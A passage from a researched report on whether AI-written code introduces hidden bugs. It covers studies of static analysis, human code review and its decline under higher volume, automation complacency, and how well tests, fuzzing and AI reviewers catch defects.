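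Static analysis is more useful here because it doesn't run the code, so it doesn't depend on how often a bug appears. In December 2024, for example, Devin added a request to an outside search service without setting a time limit. If the service accepts the request but never answers, the program may wait forever. This will probably happen very rarely, and no ordinary test would show it, but the static analysis tool flagged it at once. The code was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

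Some of the issues that Liu and colleagues classed as code smells also matter more than the name suggests. The most common, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every possible error in the same way. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage that tried to read a data file and, if anything went wrong, carried on without a message. This has no effect unless the file is damaged, in which case the program continues with missing data and nobody learns why. The developers fixed this one within hours, but the pattern is a common way for a rare failure to go unnoticed.

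The most relevant comparison is probably by Mao and colleagues, who found about equal densities of high-risk warnings. Warnings about poor error handling made up a larger share of the total in AI code, though the total was smaller. This is weak evidence against a large increase in rare bugs of the kinds that CodeQL recognises. The comparison doesn't cover rare bugs that come from a misread request, which static analysis can't detect.

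A better study would use the strongest bug-finding systems available to search AI-written and human-written code of the same age and purpose, and have experts confirm the results. Researchers then wouldn't have to wait for users to run into the bugs.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Critics of AI coding often point to outages instead of studies. Amazon's online shop had several serious failures in early 2026, including one of nearly six hours on 5 March. On 10 March the *Financial Times* reported on an internal note for a meeting of Amazon's engineers. The note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault affected a great deal at once. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors.

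Amazon disputed the report. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had not caused any of them. In that one case, the company said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an out-of-date internal document.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change can be called "AI-assisted" because an engineer asked an AI tool what to do and then made the change by hand. If that happened here, AI contributed to an outage without writing any of the code. None of the studies of public projects would attribute such a failure to AI, because a person wrote the change.

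The accounts disagree about how many incidents AI contributed to, and outsiders would need Amazon's incident reports to settle that. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has reason to play down their part, but a note written before a meeting may list causes that engineers only suspect. Even a confirmed count would not give a failure rate without the share of changes that were AI-assisted. If AI contributed to one serious incident in five, AI-assisted changes would have a better record than the rest if they made up half of all changes, and a much worse one if they made up only one in twenty.

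### Surveys and company data

In surveys, many respondents report failures caused by AI-generated code. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, commissioned a 2025 survey of 900 engineers, 72% of whom said their organisation had experienced at least one production incident caused by such code. Aikido, a security company, surveyed 450 developers and security staff, and one in five reported a serious security incident caused by AI code. Both companies market products as preventing such incidents.

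These answers are weak evidence even if everyone replied honestly. To say that AI-generated code caused a failure, an engineer has to know which lines caused it and who or what wrote them, and many companies keep no such record. People who already distrust AI may also be quicker to blame it. And a company can easily have "at least one" such failure even if its AI-generated code is no worse than the rest. If AI wrote 5% of the code, so that each incident has a 5% chance of being caused by AI code, and the company has 50 incidents a year, the chance that AI code caused at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

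DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people about how often their team releases software, how many releases need an urgent repair, and how much unplanned work goes into fixing bugs that users have encountered. It then compares the answers with how much they use AI, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused a particular failure. In its 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used more AI released more software but had less stable releases. In 2024, DORA had also linked greater AI use to lower stability, but with slightly slower delivery.

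Google sells AI coding tools, so the finding on stability is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. But the finding is still a correlation between people's own estimates. Teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI and test less thoroughly, in which case the pressure would explain at least part of the instability.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, based its 2025 report on records from companies' own systems rather than opinions. The report covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. High AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests per developer, 9% more bugs per developer and a 154% increase in average pull request size. Faros's customers are not a random sample of companies, and some bugs in the newest code had probably not been found yet.

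Taken at face value, these figures mean bugs per pull request fell by about 45%, and bugs per line fell even more. A defender of AI-assisted coding could fairly call that an improvement in quality, but users would still encounter more bugs than before, and the developers' colleagues would have about five times as much code to review.

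## What human code review catches, and what happens to it as volume grows

If reviewers have five times as much code to review, the effect on users depends on how many bugs they caught before and what they do when they run out of time. In experiments, a reviewer typically misses about half the bugs in a change, even with no backlog. Where good data exist, reviewers have responded to the extra code by writing about as many comments as before, so each change gets fewer.

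### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Systematic code review goes back to the 1970s, when Michael Fagan of IBM introduced a procedure called inspection. His 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes how it worked. About four people with fixed roles studied the code separately and then met. One explained it aloud, section by section, while the others looked for errors. A moderator made sure the author corrected every error the team found. Teams inspected roughly 150 lines an hour, in meetings of no more than two hours.

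*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspection caught 82% of the known defects in a product Fagan studied. The true share was probably lower, because the product must also have had defects that nobody found. Fagan still recommended the method thirty years later in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), when he ran a company that taught it.

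Most of the industry had moved to lighter forms of review by then, largely because review meetings took so much time. At 150 lines an hour, a 600-line change would occupy four people for four hours, or 16 working hours, not counting preparation. Researchers also found that reviewers could catch many of the defects without meeting. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a 1997 survey of the research found that the meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average.

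Today one colleague usually reviews a pull request when they have time. In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described the practice at Google, using records of nine million reviewed changes. Fewer than a quarter of the changes had more than one reviewer. The median change altered 24 lines, and the median review was over in less than four hours. Reviews can be this quick because the changes are so small.

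### How many bugs reviewers find

The clearest measurements come from experiments in which researchers plant the bugs, because they know how many there are. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change that contained two planted bugs. One was an unusual case that the code handled wrongly, and the other was a missing "break" command, which let the program run past the point where it should have stopped. Fifty-two people found the first bug, 50 found the second, and 30 found neither.

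File order also mattered. When the file with the unusual case came first, 61% of reviewers found the bug, compared with 36% when it came last. The difference for the missing command was smaller and could have been due to chance. Reviewers seem to use up much of their attention on the first files they open, which becomes a bigger problem as pull requests get longer.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. Reviewers who worked without AI found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain but did not make it behave wrongly. The researchers chose that mix because an earlier study found that 77% of the problems raised in real reviews were of this kind.

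These experiments used short, self-contained code, and the participants had no other work waiting. Reviewers on real projects may therefore do worse, though they may also do better because they know their own program and its history.

Reading speed probably matters as well. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells software for code review, published data on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. This may be partly because people read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer defects to find.

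*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes studies of real projects in which reviewers missed bugs more often when they had long queues, little experience or little knowledge of the project. Files that later turned out to be defective had also received faster reviews from fewer people.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect if the change touched many folders or if they had already done many reviews. The second result is surprising, since experience should help. The researchers suspected fatigue, because the people who have done the most reviews often have the most reviews waiting, and recommended sharing the work more evenly.

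It is harder to show that more review leads to fewer bugs after release. In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that parts of a program had up to two extra defects after release when few of their changes had been reviewed, and up to five when the reviews involved little discussion. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* repeated the analysis on the Qt data and on Google's Chrome browser. The effect of review depended heavily on which other factors the researchers included, and models without review data predicted defects about as well. Review clearly catches some bugs, but nobody can tell from these data how many more would reach users without it.

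### Understanding as a purpose of review

In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird asked developers and managers at Microsoft why they reviewed code. The most common answer was to find defects, but when the researchers classified 570 comments from actual reviews, only about 14% concerned defects, and most of those were small slips in logic. Comments suggesting better ways to write working code were about twice as common as comments about defects. Reviewers said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding what a change did and why.

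According to Sadowski and colleagues, an early Google employee introduced code review there mainly to make programmers write code that other people could understand. A review leaves at least two people who know how the code works, and either can help when it fails. A company that replaces human reviewers with an AI system loses that second person, even if the system finds just as many bugs.

### Why people miss rare targets

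People get worse at finding things that are rarely there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and his colleagues thought that after many empty images, people stop searching each one sooner.

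Experts at work show a similar pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months. The radiologists, who normally see about three cancers per thousand cases, missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12%. They knew the later session was a test, so the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference. But they presumably took more care with real patients, which should have narrowed the gap. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic, which suggests that people who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one.

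The effect may be larger for even rarer targets. In a game described by the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools in crowded pictures. When tools became rare, the share people missed rose from 10% to 31%. But half the participants could press a key to change their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool just after pressing the wrong key. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead attributes the misses to people losing concentration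 when they rarely find anything.

Most remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several that Wolfe and others tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was giving people an occasional burst of images with many targets, followed by feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms.

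Nobody seems to have tested the rare-target effect directly on code review. Searching a picture takes seconds, while reviewing code takes minutes, and the reviewer can go back to an earlier file. In that respect code review is closer to Fleck and Mitroff's version with the correction key. But a tool in a picture is visible to anyone who looks at it, whereas a reviewer has to work out that a line of code is wrong.

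The effect should be strongest for mistakes that seldom appear in the changes people review, however often those mistakes cause failures. A network request without a time limit may cause a failure once in a million uses, but if programmers often forget the limit, reviewers will see many examples and learn to look for it.

If the effect applies, better AI tools would reduce escaped bugs by less than expected. Suppose serious bugs appear in 10% of changes, and reviewers miss 19% of them, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did at that frequency when they couldn't correct their answers. Of every 1,000 changes, 19 then get through with a serious bug. If better tools reduce the bugs to 2% of changes, and reviewers miss 31% of these, about 6 get through. The number of escaped bugs falls by a factor of about three, instead of the five it would have fallen by if the miss rate had stayed the same.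 If the team also makes three times as many changes, about 19 get through again.

### Why people check reliable machines less

People also pay less attention to a machine that usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 80% when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures well in both conditions. The inattention therefore came from trust combined with workload, and reviewers of AI-assisted code may well have both.

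In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in code review by following 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on public projects over about seven months in 2025. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From people's earliest reviews to their latest, comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers also took longer to respond, probably because the requests spent longer waiting.

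Yu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against the idea that approvals rose because the agents improved. Approvals followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, although a better agent should have affected everyone at about the same time. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign of less effort.

The second argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less even when reading just as carefully. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The study didn't measure the quality of the code, so it can't show whether the reviewers' trust was justified or careless.

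Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence, though it tested reliance on an AI reviewer rather than an AI author. They gave developers a review written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers without the review found about half. If developers and GPT-4 had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71). But developers with the review also found a median of 50%. They tended to concentrate on the lines it mentioned, added little to its findings and saved no time.

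In one program, a planted error made the code convert numbers to base 8 instead of hexadecimal (base 16), and the AI review didn't mention it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own, which would keep the AI's comments from steering their reviews. Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, but people may be less inclined to look for errors that a better reviewer missed.

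### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what followed, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and the researchers consider it an unusually favourable case.

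The researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the Cursor study, to compare developers who started using AI with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, which met the target. From their comparison, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI. Even the 1.5-fold estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

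Pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
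| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

These percentages understate the change, because there were about 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but more people were now reviewing. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Because pull requests also got larger, each reviewer had perhaps three and a half times as many lines to read.

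A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. Reviewers also didn't single out AI-assisted code for less attention. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. These were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments.

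The figures on review have no comparison group, so they can't prove that AI caused the change. But AI is a plausible cause, because the timing fits and output grew faster than the number of people available to check it. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers and, towards the end, let an automatic system approve some changes.

### What flat revert rates can show

Human review declined sharply, with a third of pull requests no longer getting any, yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Defenders of AI-assisted coding can reasonably cite this as evidence. If human reviewers had been the main protection against obvious faults, reverts should have risen. Either tests and AI reviewers caught those faults instead, or human reviewers had not been catching many of them.

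But reverts mostly reflect obvious faults, so the revert rate can stay flat while hidden bugs increase. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 2% cause obvious trouble and are reverted, and 5% contain a bug that will stay hidden for a year. The team then increases its output to 3,100 changes a month, and the share with a hidden bug doubles to 10%. The revert rate stays at 2%, while the number of new hidden bugs rises from 50 a month to 310.

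AI may also make reverts less common, because an engineer who can get a correction from an agent in ten minutes has less reason to undo the whole change. He and colleagues found that pull requests for bug fixes rose about 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old bugs that nobody had had time for or new ones that AI had introduced, but it was not possible to tell which from the company's data.

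He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened a bug fix soon after merging AI-written work. In the two weeks after a merge, developers were no more likely to open a fix in the same project than a new feature. The check is coarse because the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that they cannot rule out a decline. The last changes in the data were also only weeks old, far too recent for rarely triggered bugs to have appeared.

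The company could learn more by having experts thoroughly search a random sample of the unread changes for bugs. It could also plant harmless bugs and count how many its reviewers catch, as Evans and colleagues did when they added known cancer cases to a hospital's normal work.

### Review in public projects

Public projects show a milder version of the same trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. They detected no AI-assisted pull requests in the first quarter of 2024, but by June 2026, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use. In the three quarters to June 2026, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but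 this gap disappeared when they weighted every contributor equally, so a few very active people probably caused it.

The share of pull requests that received a review held up, but the number of comments per line fell. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines were at 36% of their 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for those without signs of AI. Meanwhile, regular contributors were submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. For pull requests without signs of AI, that works out to roughly 1.3 times as many comments in total (2.8 × 0.46), spread over nearly three times as much code.

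Fewer comments per line may not mean less careful review. AI-written code can be long-winded, and extra tests or repetitive passages may need little discussion. Reviewers may also leave routine style comments to AI tools. Bodkin and colleagues, who want AI companies to prove that their staff understand the code, call the decline in comments "suggestive of reduced attention".

Human review was most clearly lacking for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, probably with automation. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in 2024 to a low of under 30%. Some of the work may have been routine updates that never needed much review.

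Other data are more reassuring. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), more than half of the coding agents' pull requests in its sample were at first merged without review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human pull requests. People may have started by treating agents as experiments and later brought them into their normal process. But agents' pull requests were still merged faster than human ones in every month, and the figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

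AI reviewers are also much less common in public projects than at the company in He and colleagues' study. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam (2026) found about 45,000 pull requests that one company's AI product had written and another's had reviewed. These made up about 1.6% of the pull requests known to come from agents, although their number was growing.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. People who feel overloaded may have been more likely to answer, but the result agrees with the company's records. Respondents wanted a clear explanation, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions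 and maintain the code, but they did not object to AI-written changes as such.

### Rules that make a person responsible

Many projects now require a person to take responsibility for AI-generated code. The Linux kernel project has long asked everyone who submits code to add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The kernel's rules for AI tools forbid AI agents from adding this line. A human has to sign, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Contributors should also name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

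Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU did so in 2025, largely because of doubts about copyright.

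Making the contributor responsible moves some of the work back to the person who saved time by using AI. This is fairer to the project's volunteers and may also improve checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified an automated system's output more often. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the code, and projects depend on contributors to disclose AI use honestly.

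Accountability also doesn't give people more time to review code. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes a senior engineer whose AI-written features had crashed his company's product twice, and whose boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He knew he should review the code carefully, but said it was "easy to just blow it off" when everyone was trying to work ten times as fast. He went back to writing most of his code by hand.

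Even careful reading may not produce the understanding that these rules assume. A reader of Newport's post described spending several days reviewing an AI-written fix, which then passed a strict review by colleagues. A week later, the reader could barely explain to a manager how it worked. This is a single anecdote, but it fits what Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers said about how hard it is to understand other people's code. People who submit AI-written code may have the same difficulty with it.

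Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose testing directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for, at least in companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them at short notice, without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on that work until someone understood it.

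The auditors could check a random sample of the work. If the staff could not explain a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If they could not explain 5% of it, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. No company has yet tried this, and an engineer who can explain how a program works may still overlook a bug in it.

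## Automated checks: tests, AI reviewers and proofs

When people read less code, automatic checks have to catch more defects. Every check needs a standard for telling right behaviour from wrong. A test relies on an answer that somebody wrote down, static analysis on a list of bad patterns, and an AI reviewer on its own interpretation of the request. Most of what each check misses is due to the limits of that standard.

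### Tests with chosen examples

In an ordinary test, a programmer or an agent chooses the input. Teams rerun these tests after every change, which is a good way to catch changes that break existing features. But the tests miss cases that nobody thought of and misunderstandings that the test's author shared with the code's author.

Even the tests of well-run projects miss a lot of faulty code. Researchers grade coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that people have checked for fairness. A later project, SWE-ABS, added stronger tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that these rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of the 14,446 solutions by 39 agents that had passed the original tests. Not all of the rejected solutions were wrong, because some of the stronger tests check for details that were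 not in the original problem.

### Randomly generated inputs

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Nobody has to specify the correct outputs, because a crash is almost always a bug. When an input reaches a part of the code that earlier inputs didn't, the fuzzer keeps that input and tries variations of it, which tests much deeper parts of the program than random inputs alone would. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities.

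In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a fuzzer could have found Heartbleed in about six hours. He combined the fuzzer with a tool that stops a program as soon as it reads memory it shouldn't. Without that tool, OpenSSL would have sent back the wrong data and kept running, and the fuzzer would have missed the bug. Fuzzing also misses most wrong results, such as an incorrect price in an online shop, because they don't crash the program. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line many times without triggering the fault, as happened with the old FFmpeg bug.

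In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries random inputs to find ones that break it. For an online shop, one rule might be that customers who return everything get back exactly what they paid. Random orders would soon include one with free delivery, and would expose refund code that pays back a delivery charge the customer never paid. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes an agent that makes a program retry failed payments without protection against charging twice. Testing a rule of one charge per order with randomly dropped connections could catch this bug.

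A property-based test misses bugs that its rules don't cover. It can't determine whether an order of exactly $50 should get free delivery, because whoever writes the rule has to know the answer first.

### Testing the tests

An agent can write hundreds of tests that run the code but check very little. *Mutation testing* is a way to detect this. A tool makes a small deliberate mistake in a copy of the program, such as changing "more than" to "at least", and runs the tests on the copy. If they all pass, they would probably have missed the same mistake in the real program. The tool repeats this with many mistakes and lists the ones that no test caught.

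Mutation testing is more useful the more its artificial mistakes resemble real ones. In 2014 René Just and colleagues examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real bug also caught artificial mistakes that the existing tests had missed. Mutation testing is weaker when the real mistake is a missing check, a common fault in agents' code, because there is no code to alter.

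### Static analysis

Static analysis takes only the code as input, so it can flag a network request without a time limit even if the request would hang only once in a million uses. It misses defects that break none of its rules, including nearly all those caused by misunderstood instructions, and some of its warnings are false alarms.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) combined static analysis with AI review. Four Claude models wrote short Python programs for 26 tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make, a second AI reviewed each program, and the first model then repaired it. Warnings from two static-analysis tools fell by 42% on average. When the model making the repairs also received the tools' warnings, the total fell by 57%. The second figure overstates the benefit of the combination, because the same tools supplied the warnings and measured the result. Between 15%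 and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new kind of warning, so code needs checking again after each repair.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI reviewers receive the code change and its description, and often the rest of the project. Some can also run the code. Because they read the description, they may notice when the code does something other than what the developer asked for, which a fuzzer or a list of bad patterns can't do.

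Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written changes to Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers ultimately judged 55 of them wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before giving a verdict.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
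|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 4 to 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% | 2 to 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 cents |

At best, an AI reviewer missed a little under half of the wrong changes, about the same share as human reviewers miss in experiments. The comparison is loose because the AI reviewers were given only defects that tests had missed.

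Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes like these, of which 167 are wrong, roughly the share that SWE-ABS found for Django. Opus 5.5 at medium effort, its default, would reject 88 of the wrong changes and accept the other 79. It would also reject about 48 correct changes, so about one rejection in three would be a false alarm. The share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%.

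The real performance may be better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have checked for something the original bug report didn't require. In those cases, the reviewer was arguably right to accept the change. On the other hand, Opus 5.5 had already memorized many of the official repairs. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the lines changed in the official repairs, not counting lines already in the reports. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through AI review, so the company had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

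*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes that people had merged and that later turned out to contain a defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. With the strongest set-up, two OpenAI models found nearly half of those rated high-severity. Since people had merged all of these changes, finding a third of the defects is a useful addition to human review. But the researchers had removed defects that an AI filter judged undetectable from the code, which made the task easier, and the models date from around 2025.

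Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that only asked its developers whether they liked the comments could easily overestimate how many bugs the tool catches.

### Whether developers act on the comments

CodeRabbit's own study counted the issues its system flagged but did not measure how many were real. An independent study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), examined developers' replies to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 public projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. Of the comments about how the code worked, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid, for example because they were mistaken or repeated an earlier point.

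These figures cover only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, out of about 333,000. A developer who disagrees with a comment is more likely to reply than one who agrees, who may just fix the code. The comments also date from before October 2025.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), another independent study, found a much higher figure. It examined about 54,700 comments by GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex in Python projects, and 71% of the discussions were marked as resolved. But people also mark a discussion as resolved when they dismiss the comment, so the true acceptance rate probably lies between the two studies' figures. When discussions stayed open and developers gave reasons, they most often said that the comment was wrong or that the design was intentional.

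### Agents that search for bugs

Reviewers check changes as they arrive. An agent can also search finished programs for defects that earlier checks missed, without waiting for a user to report them. Two recent benchmarks measure how well agents do this for ordinary bugs.

The first, Active-SWE, identifies the files for the agent to check but not what is wrong with them. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fixed the recorded bugs in 20.0% of 400 tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded 26% of the time without a bug report and 59% with one.

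*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder task, which was to find and fix as many as possible of the 4,068 known bugs in 100 whole projects. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them, at an average cost of $72 a project. Patel and colleagues had cited 9.5% for this benchmark, probably from an earlier version. Lieret and Ma's team also gave Sol progressively more help on 20 of the projects.

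| What the agent was told | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Which files to change | 11.0% |
| Which lines to change | 19.2% |
| Which lines to change, one bug at a time | 39.2% |
| What users had reported | 75.3% |
| What users had reported and which lines to change, one bug at a time | 87.3% |

Users' reports helped Sol much more than the exact location of the bug did. As in Foresight-SWE, the hard part was recognising that the behaviour was wrong.

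These scores probably understate what agents can do. They count only known bugs, so an agent got no credit for finding real bugs that nobody had recorded. An agent that broke any existing test also lost credit for all its repairs in that project. And one run can't cover a program of 292,000 lines, the average size here. Li and colleagues asked another model to check two small projects with ten known bugs each. It found and fixed none of them when told to check a whole project at once, but when it went through the files two at a time, it found and fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other.

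Low scores here don't contradict AI's success at finding old security bugs. Many security bugs cause a crash or a forbidden memory access, which a machine can confirm. Most of the bugs in SWE-sweep are bugs only because the code conflicts with what the project's documentation or other code implies. An agent has to work out the intended behaviour to find them, and it can raise false alarms if it guesses wrong. False alarms are not always a large problem, though. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 system, RepoAudit, that reported about 51 bugs, of which 40 were real.

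### Why a second check may add little

A team can run several checks one after another. If two checks each miss 20% of defects and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same defects, 20% get past both and the second check is useless. In general, for two checks that each miss a share m:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 20% and r at 0.5, both miss 12%.

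Designers of critical systems sometimes have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions together and take a majority vote, hoping that the versions won't fail at the same time. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and ran each on a million random inputs. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

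The students had not copied from one another. Some had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. Difficulty alone can lead independent reviewers to miss the same defects. Suppose 80% of defects are easy and a reviewer misses 5% of them, while 20% are hard and a reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer misses 20% overall. Two reviewers who never communicate will both miss about 13% of all defects, nearly all of them hard (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² ≈ 0.13).

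Language models' mistakes seem to overlap at least as much as the students' did. Of the 59 programs by coding agents discussed earlier, 14 gave exactly the same number of wrong outputs. *SWE-sweep* contains a more direct test of repeated checking. On the five projects with the most bugs, one attempt by a smaller OpenAI model fixed 1.6% of the bugs. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of fixing each bug, ten attempts would fix about 15%. Ten separate attempts together fixed only 4.1%, so they must have kept finding many of the same bugs. Shen and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 review 20 changes a second time, and it never changed its verdict.

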